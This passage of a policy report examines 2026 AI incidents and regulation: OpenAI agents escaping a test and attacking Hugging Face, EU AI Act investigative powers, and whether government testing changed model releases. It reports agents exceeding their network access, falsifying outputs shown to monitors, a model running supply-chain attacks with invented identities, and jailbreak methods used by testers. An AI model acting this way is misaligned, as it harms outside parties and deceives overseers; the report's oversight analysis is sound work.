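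- The exact model version, in a state that investigators can run. Locking up a dangerous model after an incident is sensible, but it should remain available for supervised experiments. Investigators also need to know how the model is related to others. OpenAI later clarified that GPT-6 Astra was not involved, as Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes. Its technical report adds that a different model from Astra's family regained the administrator access on 19 July. Anyone reviewing a safety case for Astra would want to know that.

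- The test environment, meaning the tasks, instructions, permissions, network rules and scoring software. The agents' behaviour makes sense only to someone who knows that many tasks were impossible and what the agents believed about the scorer. With a working copy, investigators could repair the broken tasks and see whether the behaviour stops.

- Interviews with staff. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the datasets had been put together. To learn why the run of 27 June continued, an investigator would have to question the people on call that day and whoever set the rules they followed. A log can record that staff closed an alert, but seldom why.

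- Computing power. OpenAI provided the computing for the analysis free. It also raised the investigators' processing limit tenfold, from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and exempted them from filters that had at first blocked their work on hacking. Buying the same amount would have cost the American testing centre about 4% of its annual budget. An investigator who relies on the developer for computing power has to accept the developer's choice of model and its limits on speed, and the developer can withdraw both.

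## Legal powers to demand information after an incident

OpenAI decided which questions METR and Redwood Research could ask when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, whereas a regulator with legal powers can choose its own. The European Commission gained such powers over developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, less than three weeks after the attack ended. Its AI Office has since used the mildest of these powers on OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Authorities in the United States and Australia have also opened inquiries, mostly under general powers that predate these models.

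### What the EU can demand, step by step

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but only for models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The Commission's AI Office can then ask questions, test the model and, in an extreme case, have it taken off the market.

Article 55 requires their developers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice sets deadlines in days, which the Act does not. Its signatories promise a first report within two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. OpenAI and Anthropic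 have signed the Code, but Meta has not, according to Tech Policy Press, so only the Act's vaguer deadline applies to it.

Each of the Code's reporting periods begins when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack on 19 or 20 July, so a five-day limit would have run out on 24 or 25 July. It could have met that deadline comfortably, even though its staff had responded to an alert about escaping agents on 27 June. The report would have gone to the AI Office and perhaps to national authorities, but Article 55 does not require a developer to warn the company its agents have attacked.

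Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to question a developer. The AI Office can ask questions without waiting for the panel, but these routes matter if the office is slow to act.

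The AI Office can demand information from developers through a request for information (RFI). The European Commission's *Article 91* covers the documents that developers must keep and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether they comply. Each RFI must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The article doesn't limit requests to a fixed list of documents, so the AI Office could plausibly ask for the alert records of 27 June and the messages staff exchanged about them.

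The AI Office would have to ask its questions in writing. The powers Mondaq describes to interview people and inspect premises come from a different article, which covers certain AI systems the AI Office supervises rather than the general-purpose models themselves. Article 91 also allows a developer's lawyers to supply the answers. The AI Office could therefore ask OpenAI why the June run continued and receive a carefully worded reply from its lawyers, without hearing from the people who were on call.

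If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is the interface through which other software sends a model requests.)

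*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. On paper, this is better access than any evaluator described so far has negotiated. METR's agreement with Anthropic, for example, excludes the model's architecture, while the regulation bars developers from imposing limits that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

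The regulation may also rule out some of the people best qualified to use that access. When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or another developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both have agreements with leading developers. The agreements don't automatically bar either organisation, but a developer could cite them to object to an appointment.

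Article 93 of the EU AI Act then lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission may also ask for measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not Article 55, which contains the duty to report incidents. It could fine a developer that hid an incident, but that part of Article 93 gives it no clear basis for ordering a report.

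The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as blocking a model from the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must first make a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. No court has considered whether the regulation can authorise such an order. A developer might argue that it cannot, because the Act authorises the regulation only to set "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that can end in a fine.

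*Article 101* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. The maximum is the same for breaking the Act's substantive rules, ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the published text contains no such limit. A developer therefore can't count on a smaller fine for withholding information than for the breach that the information would reveal.

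### The first requests, August to November 2026

Sources disagree about when the AI Office first used these powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the Office sent the first requests on 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in dealings with the AI Office, so his date is probably right. The later date falls on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, wrote about enforcement on LinkedIn. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies (Boursorama, 2026).

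It is less clear how many of them had to answer questions about safety. According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent two sets of requests for information. One concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring, and the other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, replied about safety and security. If Mondaq is right, the number that answered safety questions could be much smaller. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the AI Office did not write to every developer, because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

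OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission by 31 July, before its powers took effect. On 14 October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating the two companies over the break-ins. Constantin (2026), relaying the Euronews report without having verified it, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed, also on 14 October, that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but named no company.

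The August letters covered the same subjects, so Euronews had probably identified two recipients of the first round rather than discovered a second round. But on 1 September a Commission spokesman had said only that the Commission was "in close contact" with OpenAI and Anthropic. If the AI Office left developers it was already talking to out of the first round, the two companies may have received their RFIs later than the others.

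A second round of questions followed on 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said the companies had replied to the earlier RFIs and the AI Office was analysing their answers. The companies had also been reporting incidents, she said, but she did not have complete information. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

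Three months after gaining its powers, the EU's regulator still had to ask how many incidents there had been, which is a poor result for a reporting duty that had applied since August 2025. The question is still useful, because a company can't give a reliable number without searching its old test runs, as Anthropic did in July. A developer that has never searched would have to start or admit that it doesn't know.

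Virkkunen described RFIs as the usual first step and formal investigations as a possible next one. The word "investigating" in the October reports therefore seems to mean gathering information rather than opening the proceedings that can lead to a fine. Neither the companies' answers nor the AI Office's assessment of them is public.

The legal form of the letters is also uncertain. Mätzler says the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, under the rules for AI systems a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if its reply is misleading. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction and says the developer "shall supply the information requested". Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the form of the letters to the two companies isn't public. Whether the companies had to reply hasn't been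 settled, because they did reply.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

About 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. Lawyers quoted in the October coverage doubt that the AI Act applies to such a model, and the Act's text strongly supports their view. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* shows. A separate exemption covers research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

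According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official has offered a different reading. The Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but the Act will apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face.

The European Commission's *Recital 115* supports this reading. Under it, developers should report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, and development includes testing. But a recital only explains a law's purpose, so a court can use it to interpret an unclear article but not to create a duty that the articles exclude.

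The Commission could also argue that OpenAI's internal use of the model counts as placing it on the market. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. This argument might work for a model that writes code for a developer's European staff. It is weaker for a benchmark run in the United States, because the Act defines putting a system into service in terms of use in the Union.

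An escape doesn't fit the Act's idea of a market very well either. A developer places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not supply its research model to the company. The exception for real-world testing is also hard to apply, because OpenAI had meant to keep the test isolated and the escape was an accident.

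The Commission has a stronger case for the remaining 5% of the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was selling that model to the public, so it can't rely on an exemption for models that have not reached the market. Anthropic's break-ins involved three models, and the Commission would also have to establish whether each was already on sale in the EU when the test took place.

A court applying the ordinary meaning of the text would probably find that the Act covers Sol but not the research model. That would be odd, since both took part in the same attack and the research model did most of it. It would also give developers a reason to run their riskiest tests on unreleased models. The EU's legislators could close this gap more securely by amending the Act than an official could by interpreting it.

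For now, the dispute matters more for any penalty than for the AI Office's questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and the Office can ask how they secure, evaluate and monitor those models. A developer's method of containing test agents is relevant to both its released and unreleased models. If the Commission tried to fine OpenAI over the research model, or demanded access to it under Article 92, OpenAI would have much more reason to go to court. It could also argue that its conduct in July came before the fining power existed.

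### Other countries' powers

No jurisdiction outside the EU has a comparable sequence of powers written for AI models. The alternatives are state laws that require developers to report incidents, general powers of investigation, and parliamentary inquiries.

| Law or body | Trigger | Deadline | What it can demand | Penalty | Are internal models covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident for reports, the Commission's decision for questions | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | Documents, written answers and model access | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Disputed for models not yet on the market |
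| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A short incident report, plus regular summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident, or good reason to believe one has occurred | 72 hours | An incident report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Broadly as in California |
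| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A suspected unfair or deceptive practice | Set in each demand | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony | Contempt of court for defying a court order to comply | Yes, if relevant to the suspected practice |
| US Senate inquiry | A decision by a senator or committee | Set in the letter or subpoena | Voluntary answers, or documents and testimony under subpoena | Prosecution for contempt of Congress if a witness defies a subpoena | Yes, if relevant to the inquiry |
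| Australian parliamentary inquiry | The committee's terms of reference | Set by the committee | Documents and witnesses, though it has little hold over people abroad | Parliament can fine or imprison people for contempt | Yes, if within the terms of reference |
| UK's AISI | None | None | Nothing without the developer's agreement | None | Only by agreement |

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, covers internal models more clearly than the EU's law, and its report form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. But under the statute, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. The attack might still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. That part excludes deception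 in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI could make a reasonable argument either way. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of the people running the test, so the exclusion may not apply. It is harder to say whether some falsified command outputs amount to a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a law leaves developers to decide this for themselves, they will file few reports in doubtful cases.

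The shorter reporting deadline in New York's RAISE Act, which was not yet in force in the summer of 2026, will help only if a developer recognises that an incident is reportable. Illinois' SB 315 would add an annual audit, but that is too infrequent to give prompt notice of an incident.

The FTC can demand far more information than either state can under its reporting law, including sworn testimony from staff. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. The FTC protects consumers and competition. It can pursue a developer that misled its customers about safety, but it may have less interest in an incident that didn't harm customers or contradict a public promise.

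Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the attack in September, Axios reported. A company doesn't have to answer a senator's letter, although a committee can authorise a subpoena that compels a reply. In Australia, OpenAI had to answer questions about the Medicare incident at a parliamentary hearing in October. Hearings are a good way to get an executive to explain a delay in public, but a committee seldom has the staff or the secure systems to check the explanation against millions of lines of logs.

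AISI has none of these powers. Parliamentary committees can summon people who are in Britain, but most of the staff and records they would need are in California.

### Which powers would have made a difference in 2026?

The ranking below compares these powers by what each would have changed in the three incidents of 2026. It is an inference from those cases, and no regulator has yet used most of the powers to respond to incidents like these.

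A fixed deadline for giving notice comes first, because it is the only power that might have prevented harm. Whether it would have done so depends on when the period begins. If a developer had to report within five days of reading an alert that an agent had gained network access it should not have had, OpenAI would have had to report the events of 27 June by 2 July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face began. With a 15-day limit, the report would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was nearly over. Under the current Code, the period might not have begun, because nobody had yet identified a serious incident.

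The AI Office might not have acted on a report on 2 July. The larger benefit would probably have come inside OpenAI, because someone with authority would have had to approve the report, and the leaders responsible for incident response would almost certainly have learned what the agents' messages meant. An early trigger would also produce false alarms, so legislators would have to keep it specific. For example, staff can quickly check whether an agent has reached a network that its operators had closed to it.

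A second notice should go to whoever the agent has affected. A report to EU or California authorities would not have helped the Australian government decide whom to warn about the Medicare files.

The power to compel developers to produce logs and other records ranks second. An RFI could cover matters that OpenAI excluded from the outside investigation, such as its response to the June alert, if they were relevant to the company's compliance. It could also cover the records behind a disputed claim, such as OpenAI's statement that no agent had altered the logs shown to its monitors.

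But a legal demand would not have improved OpenAI's search for transcripts. To check for gaps, a regulator would also need to request the message-board entries, as the investigators did. It would also need to ask developers which old test runs they had searched.

A duty to preserve records is the third priority, mainly because the companies kept most of theirs. It could have saved the June messages on the agents' message board, which may be lost, and let investigators rule out late changes to the July ones. The Code requires signatories to keep the information they gather about an incident for at least five years, but a developer that hasn't recognised an incident won't have gathered any. A better rule would require staff to copy the raw logs as soon as an alert of this kind comes in. Storage costs little compared with an investigation, so legislators have little reason to leave this duty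 out.

Access to rerun the model ranks fourth. It would have let investigators test whether the agents would still have attacked if every task had been solvable. However, the Commission's right to access the research model is doubtful, and evaluators need a very secure environment to restart a model that has attacked another company. The Commission is building its own test environments, according to etailment, which cites Heise.

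An interim order to stop ranks last of the five powers only because nobody outside OpenAI knew enough to issue one in time. The attack ended three days before Hugging Face announced it and about a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. An order might have prevented the attack if a regulator had known of the earlier escape when OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, so this power depends on early notice. It would be the most important of the five in an incident where agents were still active and the developer refused to shut them down.

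### Would compulsion make developers less candid?

Developers have argued that people speak more freely when their answers can't be used against them. The Hugging Face investigation gives this some support, since OpenAI shared records freely within the agreed scope. A company facing a possible fine of 3% of its turnover would want lawyers to check every sentence first. Article 101 covers negligent errors as well as deliberate lies, so an engineer's honest guess about how many agents were involved could lead to a fine if it was wrong.

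Aviation, the usual comparison, doesn't support a purely voluntary system. Under international rules, air accident investigations exist to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The US National Transportation Safety Board can nevertheless issue subpoenas. To protect candour, the law bars courts from admitting the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The board also doesn't fine airlines, because a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, enforces the rules.

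American pilots can also report mistakes through a confidential channel that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it.

The AI Act has much less of this protection. The Commission asks the questions, runs the evaluation, and sets the fine. As act legal notes, its reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is useful, but the Commission can still act on the facts in the report. The implementing regulation protects business secrets, which is a separate concern. European courts have long held in competition cases that the Commission can compel companies to provide facts but not to confess to a breach, and the same principle should help AI developers.

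The candour objection is therefore a good reason to change how the EU uses its powers. The EU could give incident investigations to a separate body and promise lower fines to developers that report early and completely. But the objection doesn't justify having no powers. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them inadequate, and Virkkunen still learned of some incidents from newspapers. An investigator that cannot compel disclosure will probably learn more about what agents did than about the company's own decisions, as happened at OpenAI.

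Airlines also have to carry flight recorders that survive a crash, and investigators know what those recorders contain. AI investigators lack this advantage because developers decide for themselves what to log. Until a law or standard sets a minimum, even a fully candid developer may not have the record an investigator needs.

### Can regulators use what they receive?

Christoph thinks the AI Office has too few people for its task. The unit that oversees the most capable models is small, and there are even fewer qualified outside experts. He cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has been enlarging the office, according to Fortune (2026), and Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser. Recent changes to the Act have also given the office more AI systems to supervise.

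One incident can produce more evidence than investigators can practically read. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack received 1,196 transcripts of many millions of tokens each. Even if the average was only five million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours for one transcript. Reading all of them would take 160 full-time staff about a year.

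A regulator would have to use AI for most of this reading, as the investigators did. The AI Office would need its own computing budget and a model from a developer other than the one under investigation. It would also need secure systems to run that model, because no company will want a competitor to receive its transcripts.

The shortage of staff is a serious problem for powers to demand bulk logs or model access, which produce huge amounts of material or require experiments. It is much less serious for powers to require notice, preservation of records or answers to narrow questions. A five-day report can fit on two pages. Staff don't have to read a developer's logs to check whether it preserved them. If the AI Office wants to know why OpenAI let the run of 27 June continue, it can ask for that day's alert, the responders' notes and the messages in which they made the decision. A couple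 of people could probably read these in an afternoon.

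## Whether government testing has changed release decisions

AISI and CAISI have tested dozens of models between them, but developers have publicly credited them with little more than fixes to safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI reportedly shelved a model because of the company's own tests. The US government used an export order to cut customers off from two Anthropic models, but it is unclear whether a government test played any part in that decision.

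### What would count as influence

A test may have no visible effect on a release, or it may lead the developer to repair a safeguard, narrow access (for example, by reserving hacking features for vetted users), delay the release or cancel it. These responses are listed from least to most burdensome for the developer. Their benefit to the public may follow a different order, since keeping a hacking feature from anonymous customers for a year probably prevents more harm than launching it a week late.

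We can show that a government test caused one of these effects only if the finding came before the decision, the developer cites it, and the developer's own tests had not already led to the same decision. The last condition is the hardest to check. Suppose AISI tells a developer that its model can break into hospital networks, and three days later the developer restricts the model's hacking features and thanks AISI. If the developer's staff had found the same thing and drafted the restriction before AISI's report, AISI only confirmed the decision.

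Government tests that confirm a developer's own findings have some value, because the developer may find it harder to abandon a costly decision once a government has seen the same evidence. But such confirmation doesn't show that testing changes release decisions.

A count of changed releases is also a poor measure of an institute's work, because a test that finds nothing wrong shouldn't change a release decision. The relevant cases are those where the institute found a problem.

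### The repairs of 2025

The best evidence of influence comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer and browses websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked it after its release that July.

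CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses text to give the agent new instructions, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

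This case meets all three conditions about as well as any public case could. The only complication is CyberScoop's report that it was OpenAI's engineers who first considered the flaws useless. If so, OpenAI already knew about the flaws, and CAISI showed that they mattered. OpenAI's own account is the better source, and in both accounts OpenAI fixed the flaws after CAISI's demonstration.

But customers were apparently already using the product when CAISI found the flaws, so the testing made it safer without affecting whether or when OpenAI launched it.

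AISI's work with OpenAI started earlier. From May 2025, AISI tried to bypass the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that July and August. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. AISI looked for ways around the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tried again. The two teams met roughly once a week.

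AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to fix the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to train its classifiers further. OpenAI doesn't say how many reports led to no change. One group of flaws let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration to stop this.

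OpenAI also relays AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried this, but it had switched off bans for AISI's testers.

It is harder to know whether OpenAI would have found the same flaws without AISI. OpenAI had other testers, and its three campaigns of safeguard testing took more than 5,000 hours. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. These testers may also have found some of the flaws that AISI reported. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many of the flaws only AISI found.

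Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that protect its models from jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Testers could get past an early version by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the content. They also hid requests in ciphers and split harmful text into pieces that looked harmless.

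Anthropic patched the weakness involving false notes. A more sophisticated universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to resist the whole class of attack. This is a bigger change than a patch, and Anthropic explicitly attributes it to the government testers. However, Anthropic says testers found flaws "both before and after deployment" and doesn't date each one, so the restructuring may have come before or after a launch.

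Neither company mentions delaying a release because of these findings.

There is less evidence of such repairs in 2026. In July, AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally, but no developer appears to have published a corresponding list of repairs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes jailbreak testing by OpenAI's own staff and by private organisations. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks, and the company added protections against them. The card mentions AISI elsewhere, as a tester of the model's behaviour.

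### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in late August 2026, about a week before its release, to see whether the model would attack outsiders without being asked, as agents had done in real incidents that summer. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking task in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system.

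In some runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people's programs depend on. It invented identities to deceive the software's developers and made honest contributions to win their trust. It also posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

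AISI published those figures on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. But OpenAI had AISI's main findings by 3 September, when it included them in the system card. The card gives a lower rate for Astra than AISI later published: 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. If the runs were independent, that result is consistent with a true rate of roughly 9% to 15%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. AISI may have changed the scenarios, the version of the model or the definition of an attack, but neither AISI's publication nor the card explains the difference.

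The finding therefore came before the release, but OpenAI doesn't attribute any decision to it. In the card's overview, OpenAI cites its own tests to say that Astra is better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". In one of these tests, agents faced extremely hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking a nearby service that was off limits. Sol made a serious attempt to do so in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did.

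AISI's comparison of the two models gave the opposite result. Both results may be correct, because a model can leave a planted service alone and still attack an open-source project. OpenAI acknowledges that its test covers only two planted services. But AISI's result gives a specific reason to doubt the general claim, and the card gave AISI's figures for Astra but not for Sol. Readers on release day could learn that Astra sometimes attacked outsiders, but not that AISI would report it doing so at more than four times Sol's rate. It is unclear whether AISI had made that comparison by then.

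The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement left out the independent findings. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to stress that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The correction is sensible, but OpenAI doesn't connect it to AISI's work.

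Releasing Astra despite the finding was defensible. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, and it couldn't tell whether Astra attacked only because it recognised the simulation. Attacks also fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500 when AISI rewrote the scope to rule out internet access more explicitly. Anyone who runs such an agent can make the same change without waiting for OpenAI.

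### Why OpenAI limited Astra's hacking features

OpenAI narrowed access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It began with a limited set of organisations and full safeguards, and planned to open more of the defensive features to verified users over time. AISI had reported dangerous behaviour in a hacking test only days earlier, but the timing alone does not show that AISI caused the restrictions.

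OpenAI gives a different reason. It concluded from its own evaluations that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. This level is for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In one test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser to attack and intervened only for safety. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 more to adapt it to the official release. In another test, it started with limited access to a hardened operating system and took control within 12 hours.

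The outside testing that contributed to the assessment came from a private company. Irregular, which tests AI systems for hacking ability, reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. OpenAI included Irregular's results in its case for the rating but did not cite AISI there.

AISI's finding is more relevant to another new safeguard. AISI had tested for unauthorised actions by the model, and OpenAI extended its monitoring for such actions to customers' use of Astra. But according to the card, OpenAI modelled this system on one it already used internally, and had tightened its internal controls after the Hugging Face attack. AISI may have strengthened the argument for the monitoring, but OpenAI had its own reasons to introduce it.

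### A model that OpenAI shelved

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the strongest effect on a release among the documented cases, and the reported cause is OpenAI's own testing rather than a government's.

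AISI's findings about the previous model appeared on the same day and described a similar kind of fault. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* says that OpenAI suspended the launch because of those findings, but gives no source. AISI's earlier warning may have led OpenAI to look harder for the problem, but OpenAI already had good reason to look, because its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

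The cancellation delayed customers' access to a better model than GPT-6 Astra by only several weeks, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI hasn't explained how far that model differs from the shelved one, so we don't know whether OpenAI fixed the fault or relied on stronger safeguards.

### Models released without AISI's test

AISI had no early access to Mythos 5.1, and the American request to test first may also have kept it from testing Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before their release. No developer is known to have delayed any of the four launches to wait for AISI.

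At least for Mythos 5.1, this shows that Anthropic did not treat a British test as a condition of release. AISI's testing may still make a difference when it happens. If AISI had tested these models before launch, it might have found a jailbreak that Anthropic or OpenAI would have repaired, but there is no way to know. American testers may also have found faults and reported them privately.

AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December, raise a different problem with timing. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but AISI published that result almost three months after the model's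 release.

GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. AISI could have kept testing the pre-release version after the launch, so without the dates of the runs, we can't tell whether OpenAI knew the result when it decided to release the model.

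Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre used the result of AISI's test to urge organisations to review their defences, but cautioned that the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. If a hospital replaces an old server because of this warning, AISI's work will have reduced the danger without changing any release. Prompting such fixes may be the most valuable thing a tester without legal powers can do with a finding once the model is on sale.

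### The American restrictions of June 2026

The US government has interrupted access to two models, but it used trade law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the department relied on national security export controls.

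CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to be sure that it complied, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

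*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI models. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, notes that the order followed an executive order of 2 June and that the Commerce Department ended the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. No government test of a model is known to have harmed a developer as much.

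The order clearly caused the interruption, but the reason for the order is unclear. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's view that there may have been a "misunderstanding" over some security flaws in Fable 5. Officials had apparently heard about a fault in the model, but these accounts don't show that CAISI found it. A different agency, a customer or a security researcher could have reported it. The public has no way of knowing whether CAISI found the flaws, but if it did, this would be the most consequential government test so far.

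The restrictions also influenced government testing, because Anthropic agreed to more early access for the US government in order to get them lifted. Anthropic also agreed to strengthen its safeguards. This is a case of a government bringing about a repair in 2026, but it did so by cutting off customers, and no published finding shows what problem the repair addressed.

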